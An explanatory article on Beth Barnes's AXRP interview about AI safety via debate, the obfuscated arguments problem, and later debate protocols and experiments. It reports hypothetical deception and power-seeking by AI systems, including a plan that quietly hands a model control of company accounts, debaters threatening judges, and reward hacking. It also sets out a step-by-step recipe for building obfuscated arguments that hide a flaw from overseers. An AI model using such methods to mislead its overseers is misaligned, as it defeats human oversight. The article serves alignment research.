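# Beth Barnes's AXRP interview on debate and the obfuscated arguments problem

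## What is AI safety via debate, and what had Barnes tested?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check for themselves. Two copies of a model argue for rival answers, a human judge picks the better answer, and training rewards the copy that won. On 8 April 2021, AXRP, a podcast about research on the risks of advanced AI, published Daniel Filan's interview about the method with Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI. Barnes had organised debates between people to test the method, and had stopped working on it by the time of the interview. The problem was that a debater defending a wrong answer can often win with a long argument containing a mistake that nobody can locate. This mattered because debate was meant to let people trust conclusions whose full justification is far too long to read.

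### Knowing what the model knows

The work's aim came from Paul Christiano, who had worked with Barnes at OpenAI. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and Christiano simplifies this to a target that people should be able to know everything the model knows. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 report, says more concretely that if a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should also report those consequences.

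Suppose a model proposes a business plan that would, several steps later, give the model control of the company's accounts. If the model knows this and reports it, a supervisor can reject the plan and train the model not to propose similar ones. The supervisor can also catch deception by asking such a model whether it is deceiving anyone, since it would answer truthfully. Debate gives the model an incentive to report what it knows. One copy of the model recommends the plan, and another objects that the plan would give the model power. If the critic can support the objection, the judge rates the plan lower.

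None of this helps with harm that the model does not foresee, as in Barnes's example of a robot that walks off a cliff because it does not know what cliffs are. Barnes also told Filan that full access to a model's knowledge is fairly clearly enough to catch treachery, but less clearly necessary, and hoped that it was not. If it isn't, a method could extract much less than everything the model knows and still expose many dangerous plans.

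### HCH, amplification and debate

Barnes explained debate using an imaginary ideal called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person deciding where to go on holiday can consult as many copies of themselves as they like. One copy looks up flight prices, another compares climates, another checks passports and travel restrictions, and any of them can hand smaller questions to further copies. The copies pass their answers back up the tree until the person at the top can choose. Everyone in the tree is a human trying to give a good answer, so the hope is that the final answer is trustworthy.

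Amplification (in full, iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA) is Christiano's proposal for approximating such a tree with machine learning. Developers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks, such as looking up fares. The person then tackles the whole holiday question with that model's help, and the developers train a second model to imitate the pair. The second model approximates a tree two levels deep, and each repetition adds depth. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested a version of this loop on five toy computing problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained directly on the correct answers. But a hand-written program, not a person, split up the questions, so the tests don't show whether people can split up messy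 real ones.

Debate uses the same kind of tree but visits much less of it. In the version in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that introduced the method, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They follow the one line of argument that decides the choice, without listing every beach, fare and average temperature. They stop when neither expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

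### Why one path might vouch for the whole tree

One debater's argument can be pictured as a tree, with a claim at the top, sub-claims that support it, and so on down to leaves that a human can check. The opponent moves down the tree looking for a bad leaf. An opponent who wants to win and can see the whole tree will choose a path to a flaw if there is one. So if the leaf at the end of the path is sound, the judge has some reason to think that all the others are too.

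For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below one million. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again says which count is wrong, and after about twenty splits they disagree about a single number. The judge can settle the original claim by checking whether that number is prime, which is much easier than checking every number below a million.

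Irving and colleagues proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who inspects just one model's answer and supporting evidence can settle only problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions come with short, checkable proofs.

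The outcome depends on Bob. If he points to the wrong half, the judge sees no error in the transcript and accepts Alice's false total. Barnes said in the interview that a win is evidence for the winning answer only if the other side raised the criticisms that mattered. A person who finds a single debate convincing has therefore learned rather little. The method is supposed to work through training, where a model learns over many debates to open with answers it could defend against a strong opponent. After that, its users can take the opening answer and skip the argument. A second model, trained to imitate the human judges, can do most of the judging.

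The 2018 paper included one small test, with software in all three roles. Two players argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to an image classifier that acted as judge. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the liar could keep changing its answer. Holding the liar to one answer turned out to be just as important when people debated.

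### Physics puzzles and lay judges

Debate was practical to test with people standing in for future models because it takes only two debaters and a judge, whereas acting out an HCH tree with thirty nodes takes thirty people, each ignorant of the wider problem. The first round of work ran through the second half of 2019, and *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the set-up. Two debaters who understood physics argued before a judge who knew much less. One honestly defended the correct answer, the other defended a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked, and the judge had to tell which was which.

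The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but mislead nearly everyone. In a typical one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level will fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

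At first the debaters wrote up to 350 characters of free text per turn. The judges, hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, rushed. The team then tried clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably. This second failure was more informative because it pointed to a problem with the format. The team gave up on statistical comparisons and began looking for dishonest tricks and rules that would defeat them.

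For later debates, the team recruited judges through Positly, another online service. To qualify, a judge had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics question screened out people who already understood the subject, since their judgments could not show whether debate helps people supervise a system that knows more than they do.

Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work and described it as fiddling around, which seems fair. If a person can cheat under some set of rules, a capable model surely can too, so the failures are good evidence against those rules, but the cases where people tried to cheat and could not are much weaker evidence that the rules would stop a model.

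### The tricks, and the rules that answered them

The most common trick was evasion. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked what would happen if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater didn't want to answer, so they claimed not to understand the question and asked one of their own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Barnes thought closer reading would not have helped, because a layperson listening to two physicists who each allege a mistake in the other's reasoning can't tell which allegation to pursue.

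Barnes and colleagues replaced free text with structured rounds. Both debaters moved at the same time, so neither could impose a misleading framing before the other had spoken. Each made an argument of two to four claims, within 250 characters, and raised objections to the other's claims. The next round was entirely about one disputed objection. The judge ruled on the last and narrowest dispute, which decided the debate. A dishonest debater could no longer change the subject once the debate had moved to a weak point.

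The remaining problem was who decides where the debate goes next. A judge would have to guess. If a coin flip gives the choice to one of the debaters, the dishonest one can use each of its turns to return to the same unhelpful question, and the debate never reaches anything a judge can settle. Barnes considered endless draws as damaging as dishonest wins, because a method that keeps producing draws is unusable.

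The solution was to have both debaters say, after each round, whether they would give up a small part of their score to pick the next branch. If only one is willing, that debater picks; if both are, one of them is chosen at random to pick; if neither is, the debate ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a win is worth 100 points and a debater gives up 2 points for each choice. An honest debater who needs ten choices to reach the opponent's mistake gives up 20 points and gains 100. A dishonest debater can also make ten choices, but the honest argument has no mistake to find, so they lose the 20 points and gain nothing. The rule therefore makes debaters reveal what they know about where the error is. It assumes that the honest debater knows this, and the one flaw that no rule change fixed arises when they don't.

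Shifting meanings were harder to deal with. In one puzzle, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but the total amount of water pushed aside need not, so the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. Each step of the argument works under one meaning, but no single meaning works for both. Since the debate follows only one branch, the dishonest debater can wait to see which step is attacked and then adopt the meaning that defends it.

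Cross-examination takes that freedom away. The system saves a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy. The copy has no record of the rest of the debate, so when asked whether "the iceberg" includes the air, it can't pick the answer that suits the later argument. If it answers consistently, the honest debater can attack whichever step fails on that reading, and if it answers at random, repeated questioning will show the judge the contradiction. The idea grew out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss, and Barnes said it was the rule they were most pleased with.

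Because nobody can save a copy of a person, the human debates tested only substitutes for the rule. In one, a debater surprised by an answer could rewind the debate to the original statement and continue from there, which required some good faith from both sides. Another brought in a teammate who had read the debate only up to the statement in question. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the real rule might make training unstable, because it rewards a model for being unpredictable to one copy of itself while coordinating with others.

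### Persuasive models and human judges

Filan raised the objection that most people raise first, which is that a model trained to win over human judges may learn to produce convincing but wrong arguments. Barnes agreed that this is "definitely a problem", but thought that people are too discouraged by political debate, where hardly anyone has tried to design the rules to favour truth. Short statements, structured rounds and cross-examination already make a debate very different from two people talking at each other. Designers could also ban certain kinds of rhetoric, appoint monitors to watch for anything suspicious, or let debaters challenge each other's methods of persuasion. They could stop training before the model finds the most persuasive argument available, since that argument is the most likely to exploit some quirk of the human mind.

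Later evidence partly supports this reply. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. If those beliefs are true, this gives honesty the advantage that debate needs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google researchers trained models on mathematics problems with another AI as judge. When they trained a single model to please the judge, its scores kept rising while its real accuracy peaked early and then fell. Debate training reduced this problem. However, an AI judge marking mathematics is an easier case than a person weighing a contested question, and the evidence on human judges is less encouraging. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that debate's rules must allow for human judges' weaknesses. It suggests having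 judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they name a winner, but this remedy still needs testing.

In 2021, Barnes conceded that they did not expect anyone to offer strong assurance that rules which hold against human cheats would also hold against far more capable models. They argued instead that if people do not lean even slightly towards the truth when judging two equally matched debaters, the prospects for overseeing such models look poor anyway. That is a fair reason to try debate, but it gives no grounds for trusting the results.

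Later in the interview, Barnes returned to the subject unprompted, worried that a debater might persuade the judge to stop following the rules altogether. Better rules would not prevent this. For instance, the debater might ignore the question and tell the judge that they will suffer horribly unless they choose its answer. Both the theory and the human debates had rested on the assumption that judges follow their instructions.

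## What is the obfuscated arguments problem, and what does it mean for debate and amplification?

Debate depends on a claim central to Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Their proof covered only debaters with unlimited computing power. Most experts believe that the classes of problems in such proofs include many that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, so Filan asked Barnes whether anyone could train models to debate them well. Barnes said Filan was "completely right" and that this had become more of a worry. A model may have clever tricks for some problems that look hopeless to people, but not for every hard problem.

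### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes's example was RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large, unknown primes. It belongs to a series of public challenges. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reported factoring another number in the series with help from the AI model Claude. That number has 896 binary digits, a record, while RSA-2048 has 2,048. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors such attempts, still listed RSA-2048 as unfactored on 1 December 2026 and estimated that factoring it would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896.

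Suppose two models debate whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself, and the dishonest debater says it has none. In the interview, Barnes gave a crude version of the dishonest debater's argument, which is that there is no factor because the opponent can't name one. Barnes and Christiano give a better version, in which the dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which to attack, because the dishonest debater picked X so that both seem equally likely.

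This is like the prime-counting debate between Alice and Bob, except that Bob no longer knows which half is wrong. If he always knew, each answer would halve the range in which a factor could lie, and after about a thousand answers he would have factored RSA-2048.

The honest debater has a good argument of their own. A computer can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The honest debater runs such a test and supports it with a two-step proof, which says first that a certain lemma is true and second that the lemma implies the test is reliable. The dishonest debater then makes the same complaint the honest one did, saying that one of the steps must be wrong but that they don't know which.

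A judge who asks for more detail gets similar answers from both sides. Each debater presents a long argument and says that the other's contains a mistake, but that they can't find it. All the steps in the honest argument and almost all the steps in the dishonest one are correct, so a judge who checks only a few is unlikely to see a difference.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate in practice. The proof for the primality test is fairly short, and finding a mistake in it would be much easier than factoring a huge number. The honest debater can therefore argue that the opponent would have found any mistake in the proof by now, while the dishonest debater can't argue that the factors would have been found if they existed. Judges could also learn to reject arguments that depend on a search known to be this hard. In a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*,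 a 2024 post about the theory of debate, Barnes suggested trying to build a misleading argument about primality testing itself, to see what makes that difficult.

The worry is about subjects where the judge doesn't know how easy a mistake would be to find. Even in mathematics, experts have believed some faulty proofs for years.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a wrong answer, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can tell where. The problem, as Barnes and Christiano state it, is that they see no way to distinguish these arguments from honest arguments that are conjunctive, meaning they fail if even one step, or a handful of steps, is false.

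| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that looks like it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Both debaters know it is wrong | Both debaters know it is right |
| Steps | A few are false, which is enough to ruin the argument | All are true, but a few false ones would ruin it |
| Size | Too large for random checks to find a false step | Too large for random checks to rule out a false step |
| Opponent's reply | "Something here is wrong, but I can't tell you what" | The same |

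The honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one, a condition the RSA-2048 example fails. The opponent may not have been able to find the flaw, or the honest debater may not know whether the opponent would have. The honest debater may also know this only from having seen many similar problems, and be unable to explain it to the judge.

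Irving and others had raised the general difficulty years earlier. The 2018 paper describes a related trick, in which a debater simulates a random process and chooses the noise so that each step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language can often create this situation on purpose, though they had not tested this systematically.

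### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano's method goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with the answer that the debater has to defend.
2. Find a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Check that the sub-claim would really help to support the answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly use it.
4. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer. Then defend each of those two claims in the same way.

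After many rounds, the debater is either defending something that happens to be true or has many unrefuted false claims that make a false answer easy to defend. The debater never needs to know which claims are false, so cross-examination doesn't help. A saved copy of the debater can answer every question consistently without revealing where the flaw is, because it doesn't know either.

Barnes and colleagues had described an early version of the trick in their report on the 2019 work. Suppose that both debaters can count primes exactly in short ranges but can only estimate the number in longer ones. The exception is one very long range, for which they know the exact total. The dishonest debater claims a total that is 8 too high (the numbers here are invented), estimates the count for each half, and adjusts both estimates so that they add up to the false total. Each half's count is now about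 4 too high, well within the uncertainty of the estimates. After the next split, each quarter's count is about 2 too high. After ten splits there are 1,024 short ranges, and only about 8 of them contain an error. An honest debater who guesses at every split will probably end up at a range where the dishonest debater's count is correct.

The 2020 post makes the same point precisely with an example from formal logic. P ⇒ Q means "if P, then Q", which in logic is false only when P is true and Q is false. The dishonest debater must defend a false claim, F. There is another claim, A, that both debaters consider 50% likely to be true. The dishonest debater asserts both A and A ⇒ F. Together these would prove F, so one of them must be false, but nobody knows which.

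The debater now picks two more claims, B and C, each also 50% likely. They use B to defend A, and C to defend A ⇒ F. This gives four leaves:

- 1.1: B ⇒ A
- 1.2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- 2.1: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- 2.2: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Suppose first that A is true. Then 1.1 and 1.2 are both true because each ends in a true claim, and A ⇒ F is false because A is true and F is false. If C is true, 2.1 is false because it goes from a true claim to a false one, and 2.2 is true because it starts from a false claim. If C is false, 2.1 is true, and 2.2 is the false leaf because it goes from a true claim to a false one.

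Now suppose A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, so 2.1 and 2.2 are true. If B is true, 1.1 is false and 1.2 is true. If B is false, 1.1 is true and 1.2 is false.

| A | B | C | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | 2.1 |
| True | Either | False | 2.2 |
| False | True | Either | 1.1 |
| False | False | Either | 1.2 |

Exactly one of the four leaves is false in every case, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The debater can keep splitting claims this way, because each split turns a true claim into two true claims and a false claim into one true and one false. After ten levels, one of 1,024 leaves is false, so checking a leaf at random finds the error about 0.1% of the time. After twenty levels, there are more than a million leaves. The example is schematic, since B ⇒ A is no easier for a judge to check than A. It shows how a debater can make one error hard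 to find in a large tree, but not how the tree reaches steps that a person can check.

It also shows why the payment rule from the human debates fails here. In the earlier invented numbers, a win is worth 100 points and each choice of branch costs 2. Reaching a leaf takes ten choices, which cost 20 points. An honest debater who has to guess each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false leaf, so the expected gain from paying 20 points is only about a tenth of a point. The honest debater does better not to pay, but so does a dishonest debater facing a sound argument, so the judge learns nothing from a refusal.

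### The physics trees

Barnes encountered the problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts further from one pipe than from another. Barnes believed that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side cited Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and argued that if one pipe has higher pressure, its water should squirt further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

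A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. But the judge would then be comparing two whole arguments, which is much harder in an unfamiliar subject than ruling on one small claim.

The team then wrote out obfuscated argument trees for questions about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easier way to find it than to look at every node. As far as they could see, they could write such a tree for every physics question they were studying.

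The honest trees were too similar to the dishonest ones to be reassuring. Two of them had around 30 nodes each with less than half the tree expanded. The debaters gave probabilities for their claims, and their largest disagreement at any leaf was about 100% versus 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. Such small differences matter when an argument needs every step to be true. An argument with sixty independent steps, each 99% likely to be true, has about a 55% chance of being sound, and at 96% per step the chance is about 9%.

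Another honest tree, for a puzzle about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes before its second branch reached a leaf. Its author thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one particular node. The debater would need to go back and rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including the slight buoyancy from the surrounding air.

Barnes and Christiano considered two ways of telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones. The first is that an obfuscated argument doesn't reflect the debater's real reasons for believing the answer. But an honest argument may not either, because an expert often reaches an answer through shortcuts and instincts, and must then replace these with explicit steps that a layperson can follow. The second is that obfuscated arguments are long, complicated and conjunctive, but the honest ones were too.

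A reader of the post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step. However, an expert might be suspicious only because a certain approach to physics problems tends to get messy, and a judge who hasn't solved many physics problems can't assess that. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics sometimes looked fishy to them, but that they would have no idea what a reasonable argument in quantum physics looked like.

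### What debate loses

Theoretical results had suggested that debate could settle very hard questions. Irving and colleagues' result covered PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check line by line, though the proof's length can double with each symbol added to the question.

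No judge could read such a proof, and even one stage of the calculation might be too large to describe in a debate. But the honest debater can cross-examine the opponent about any single entry in the calculation. The dishonest debater is in effect committed to one complete proof, and the honest debater can look for the bad line in it.

An honest debater with unlimited computing power will find that line. Nobody expected real models to have such power, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a model's own concepts would let it solve problems whose human-readable explanations were exponentially long. Debate would then spell out only the disputed part of the explanation. They came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters can solve only problems in P (those a computer can solve in a reasonable time), judges can trust only conclusions in MA.

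MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin is powerful but can't be trusted. He gives Arthur a proof of reasonable length, and Arthur checks it quickly, using some random choices and accepting a small chance of error. In practice, MA covers roughly the conclusions for which someone can write out a full proof and have it checked.

An honest debater who has to guess where the flaw is does no better than chance, so the developers could instead have one model write out the argument and then check steps at random. Barnes told Filan that debate and random checking are fairly clearly equivalent for purely conjunctive arguments, where every step must hold, but that this is less clear when an argument offers several alternatives and needs only one of them to hold. Barnes had given up on the full proofs and wasn't sure everything was right.

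*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a formal account of the lost efficiency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and that each step takes another 1,000 to explain to a person. A full explanation takes a million steps. A debate takes only 2,000, because the first model writes out its own 1,000 steps, the opponent disputes one, and the first model explains that one. But the first model can fill in answers that neither side can verify, with just one of them wrong. The opponent then has to go through the explanations of all 1,000 steps, which again takes a million steps.

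Another reader asked why the debaters couldn't each write out a detailed argument at the start and then quote passages from the other's. Barnes replied that this works, and was close to how they imagined running debate in practice, but it limits the method to arguments short enough to write down. Such arguments could still be much longer than an unaided person could check. Barnes and Christiano also thought judges could trust a larger argument if it would take many flaws to overturn it. But they believed many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. An expert can often be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write out, in any reasonable time, an argument that would make a layperson 90% sure.

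### What amplification loses

Amplification has no debaters, but it relies on the same kind of tree. In a comment on the 2020 post, Barnes wrote that the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting a question into sub-questions, some of which the model can't answer.

For instance, suppose a person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime. They divide the possible factors into a million ranges and ask the model whether each range contains a factor. A model that always answers "no" will be right about all but one or two ranges. The person combines the answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. The developers then train the next model to imitate this. Barnes argued that the only way to reliably distinguish such a tree of questions from one that splits the question well and gets the right answer is to unpack the whole tree, which amplification is supposed to make unnecessary.

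Debate rewards a model for finding obfuscated arguments. In the basic form of amplification, the problem arises only if a person happens to split the question in a bad way, so it may be rarer. But there is also no opponent to object that the final answer is wrong.

Irving and colleagues had already explained why debate and amplification should share their weaknesses. Computer scientists can define the complexity class PSPACE either through games of reasonable length, which resemble debate, or through questions answered using sub-questions, nested to a reasonable depth, which resemble amplification. Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and amplification assumes that lying is harder than asking the questions that would expose a lie.

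Barnes therefore treated debate mainly as an easier way to study amplification. They told Filan that they mostly did not expect anyone to train AI systems with debate, and thought Christiano felt the same. If a dishonest debater has a winning strategy, amplification probably has a matching problem. If no dishonest strategy can win or even force a draw, amplification should work. On this view, the detailed rules of the human debates were almost irrelevant in themselves, but changing them was a way to find out which problems were superficial and which were deep.

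Irving, who devised debate while trying to understand amplification, was more inclined to use something like debate directly. The methods can also be combined, for example when a person judges debates with an earlier model's help. Barnes said she sometimes worried that they treated all these proposals as interchangeable too readily. Irving and colleagues had called the equivalence "far from exact", partly because amplification gives a model feedback on each step, while debate gives feedback only on the whole game.

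## Does the problem arise in practice, and can better rules avoid it?

Discussing the physics trees, Barnes told Filan that the team "came up with a bunch of these arguments, eyeballed them" and decided that a practised debater could get good at writing them. Nobody had shown this robustly. Barnes felt pessimistic, but did not think the evidence should necessarily convince other people.

One experiment would be to have some physicists write obfuscated arguments and others look for the flaws. If the writers won, that would be good evidence that the problem is real. A loss would be weaker evidence against it, because models might master a strategy that people are naturally bad at, as Barnes pointed out in a comment on the 2020 post. A win might not carry over to models either, since a flaw that a physicist can't find in an hour might be obvious to a model.

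In June 2025, commenting on a new set of debate rules, Barnes described two broad hopes. One is that obfuscated arguments rarely come up in practice. The other is that some protocol could distinguish debates in which the debaters would know where a flaw was from debates in which they wouldn't.

### Is the problem rare?

The problem could be rare because obfuscated arguments are hard to write. Barnes conceded that the 2020 recipe may not work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. At every level, the recipe needs a new sub-claim that neither debater can judge, and many subjects may not have enough of these.

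The problem could also be rare because honest debaters usually have better arguments than a long chain of steps. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest side in the physics debates had used poor tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. In the pipe debate, for example, a debater might have added a measurement or a second derivation to the perpetual motion argument, so that a mistake in one would not invalidate the others.

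Barnes also thought it easy to find exceptions. Christiano's example was a model that learns to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. It may know what a sentence means without having a compact argument for that meaning. How common such cases are is an empirical question, and Irving replied that experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a demanding standard, such as whether they reach the right answer very reliably. Researchers who only want a significant gain over a baseline need many debates, so each one has to be cheap and therefore too shallow for an obfuscated argument.

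### What the experiments of 2026 tested

The largest training experiment is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Google DeepMind's researchers trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both Alice, who solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who writes one critique. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. On problems not used in training, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% when the judge marked Alice's work without a critique, and 77.3% when training used the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

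The result depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle mistake.

This experiment did not test obfuscated arguments, because the judge read Alice's whole solution and Bob never had to guess which branch of a large tree to follow. The researchers came closest when they prompted Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but training soon led her to ignore the prompt, and the researchers suspect that solving the problem was an easier way to win. That result is encouraging for short mathematical solutions, where a deliberate error is hard to hide.

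In another experiment, they used the true answers to train Bob, in one run to tell right solutions from wrong ones and in another to convince the judge of the right verdict. Bob learned the first task well but made slow progress on the second. A related difficulty, then, is that a debater who can tell that an answer is wrong may still struggle to convince a weaker judge.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested debate in 2026 without training any of the models. One model proposed a solution to a problem in code, logic or mathematics, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. They compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge hears only from the model that proposed the solution. Debate raised the judge's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points over consultancy when Gemini 3.1 Pro debated logic puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash judged. With a much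 weaker pair of Qwen models on coding problems, the gain was 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Rebuttals after the critic's opening statement added almost nothing. The judges also seemed to defer to the critic more than they checked its reasoning, and they did far worse when the critic was wrong. Because the critic was free to agree with a correct solution and nobody was trying to win with a wrong one, the study can't show whether a determined liar could hide a flaw. Its short exchanges would also give a liar little opportunity to do so.

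Neither study makes the problem look rarer or more common than it did in 2021. A better test would need questions whose arguments are long and hard to check. One suggestion in the 2025 discussion was to show the debaters, but not the judge, a textbook proof, and ask whether the textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater could then offer a correct proof that the textbook doesn't use. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

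### The early remedies

The remedies discussed in 2020 and 2021 all fall short. A ban on suspicious kinds of argument would also have excluded the honest physics arguments. A debate about whether an argument is suspicious can depend on experience that a layperson can't check. Writing out whole arguments in advance works only for short ones.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) made the last idea precise. The debaters write out the full argument, and a human needs to check only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. The honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem directly, but it can't get by with exploring only a small part of the argument, which was the original hope.

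Barnes and Christiano had already pointed out that a model's argument may match the model's own concepts so well that the model would detect any mistake, but it may have no way to convince the judge of this.

### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol that Barnes was commenting on in 2025 takes a different approach, which is to stop asking the honest debater to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

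1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other. If these imply a different probability for the claim than the one he gave before, Alice gains if she called the direction correctly and loses if she didn't.
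4. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for higher stakes.
5. At the last level, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob had to choose one to attack and had a one in ten chance of picking the false one. Under the new rules, he says that each is 90% likely to be true. Alice picks one, says that 90% is too low, and a human judges the sub-claim. She gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is zero, and it would also be zero if she said that 90% was too high.

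Alice also gets a small opening reward if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. She can count on this reward if she is truthful but mostly can't if she lies, so honesty earns her more.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't tell from the truth well enough to gain by it, on average over many questions. He needs more computing power than Alice, by an amount that grows at least eightfold with each sub-claim added to a split, so the splits have to be small. The proof shows only that such a Bob exists. Nobody could run the procedure it uses to construct him, since every step requires the true answers.

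Now suppose the claim is true because all ten sub-claims are true, and Bob is the liar. He says the claim is false because exactly one of the ten is false, but he doesn't know which, and again gives each a 90% chance of being true. His numbers are consistent, and he is wrong by only 10 percentage points on any sub-claim. If the next split also has ten parts, he can be wrong by only one point on each. Repeated splitting therefore turns a complete lie about the original claim into errors too small for Alice to earn much from.

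To prevent this, honest arguments have to be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For the ten-part argument, ρ is 10. If the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so that when Bob's lie is exposed, Alice recovers whatever she lost earlier. The 2025 version's definition of stability made its main theorem false. Chen, Li and Xun found the mistake, corrected it and joined as authors.

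If an honest Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of that kind. The protocol doesn't need stability for soundness (a dishonest prover can't win with a false claim), but it does for completeness (an honest prover can win with a true one).

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments, and said that it did not solve the examples in the 2020 post. Barnes had always seen the problem as one of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also rejects honest arguments that look the same. One reply was that most people who knew about the problem had not understood that it affected only completeness, so the result should change their minds significantly.

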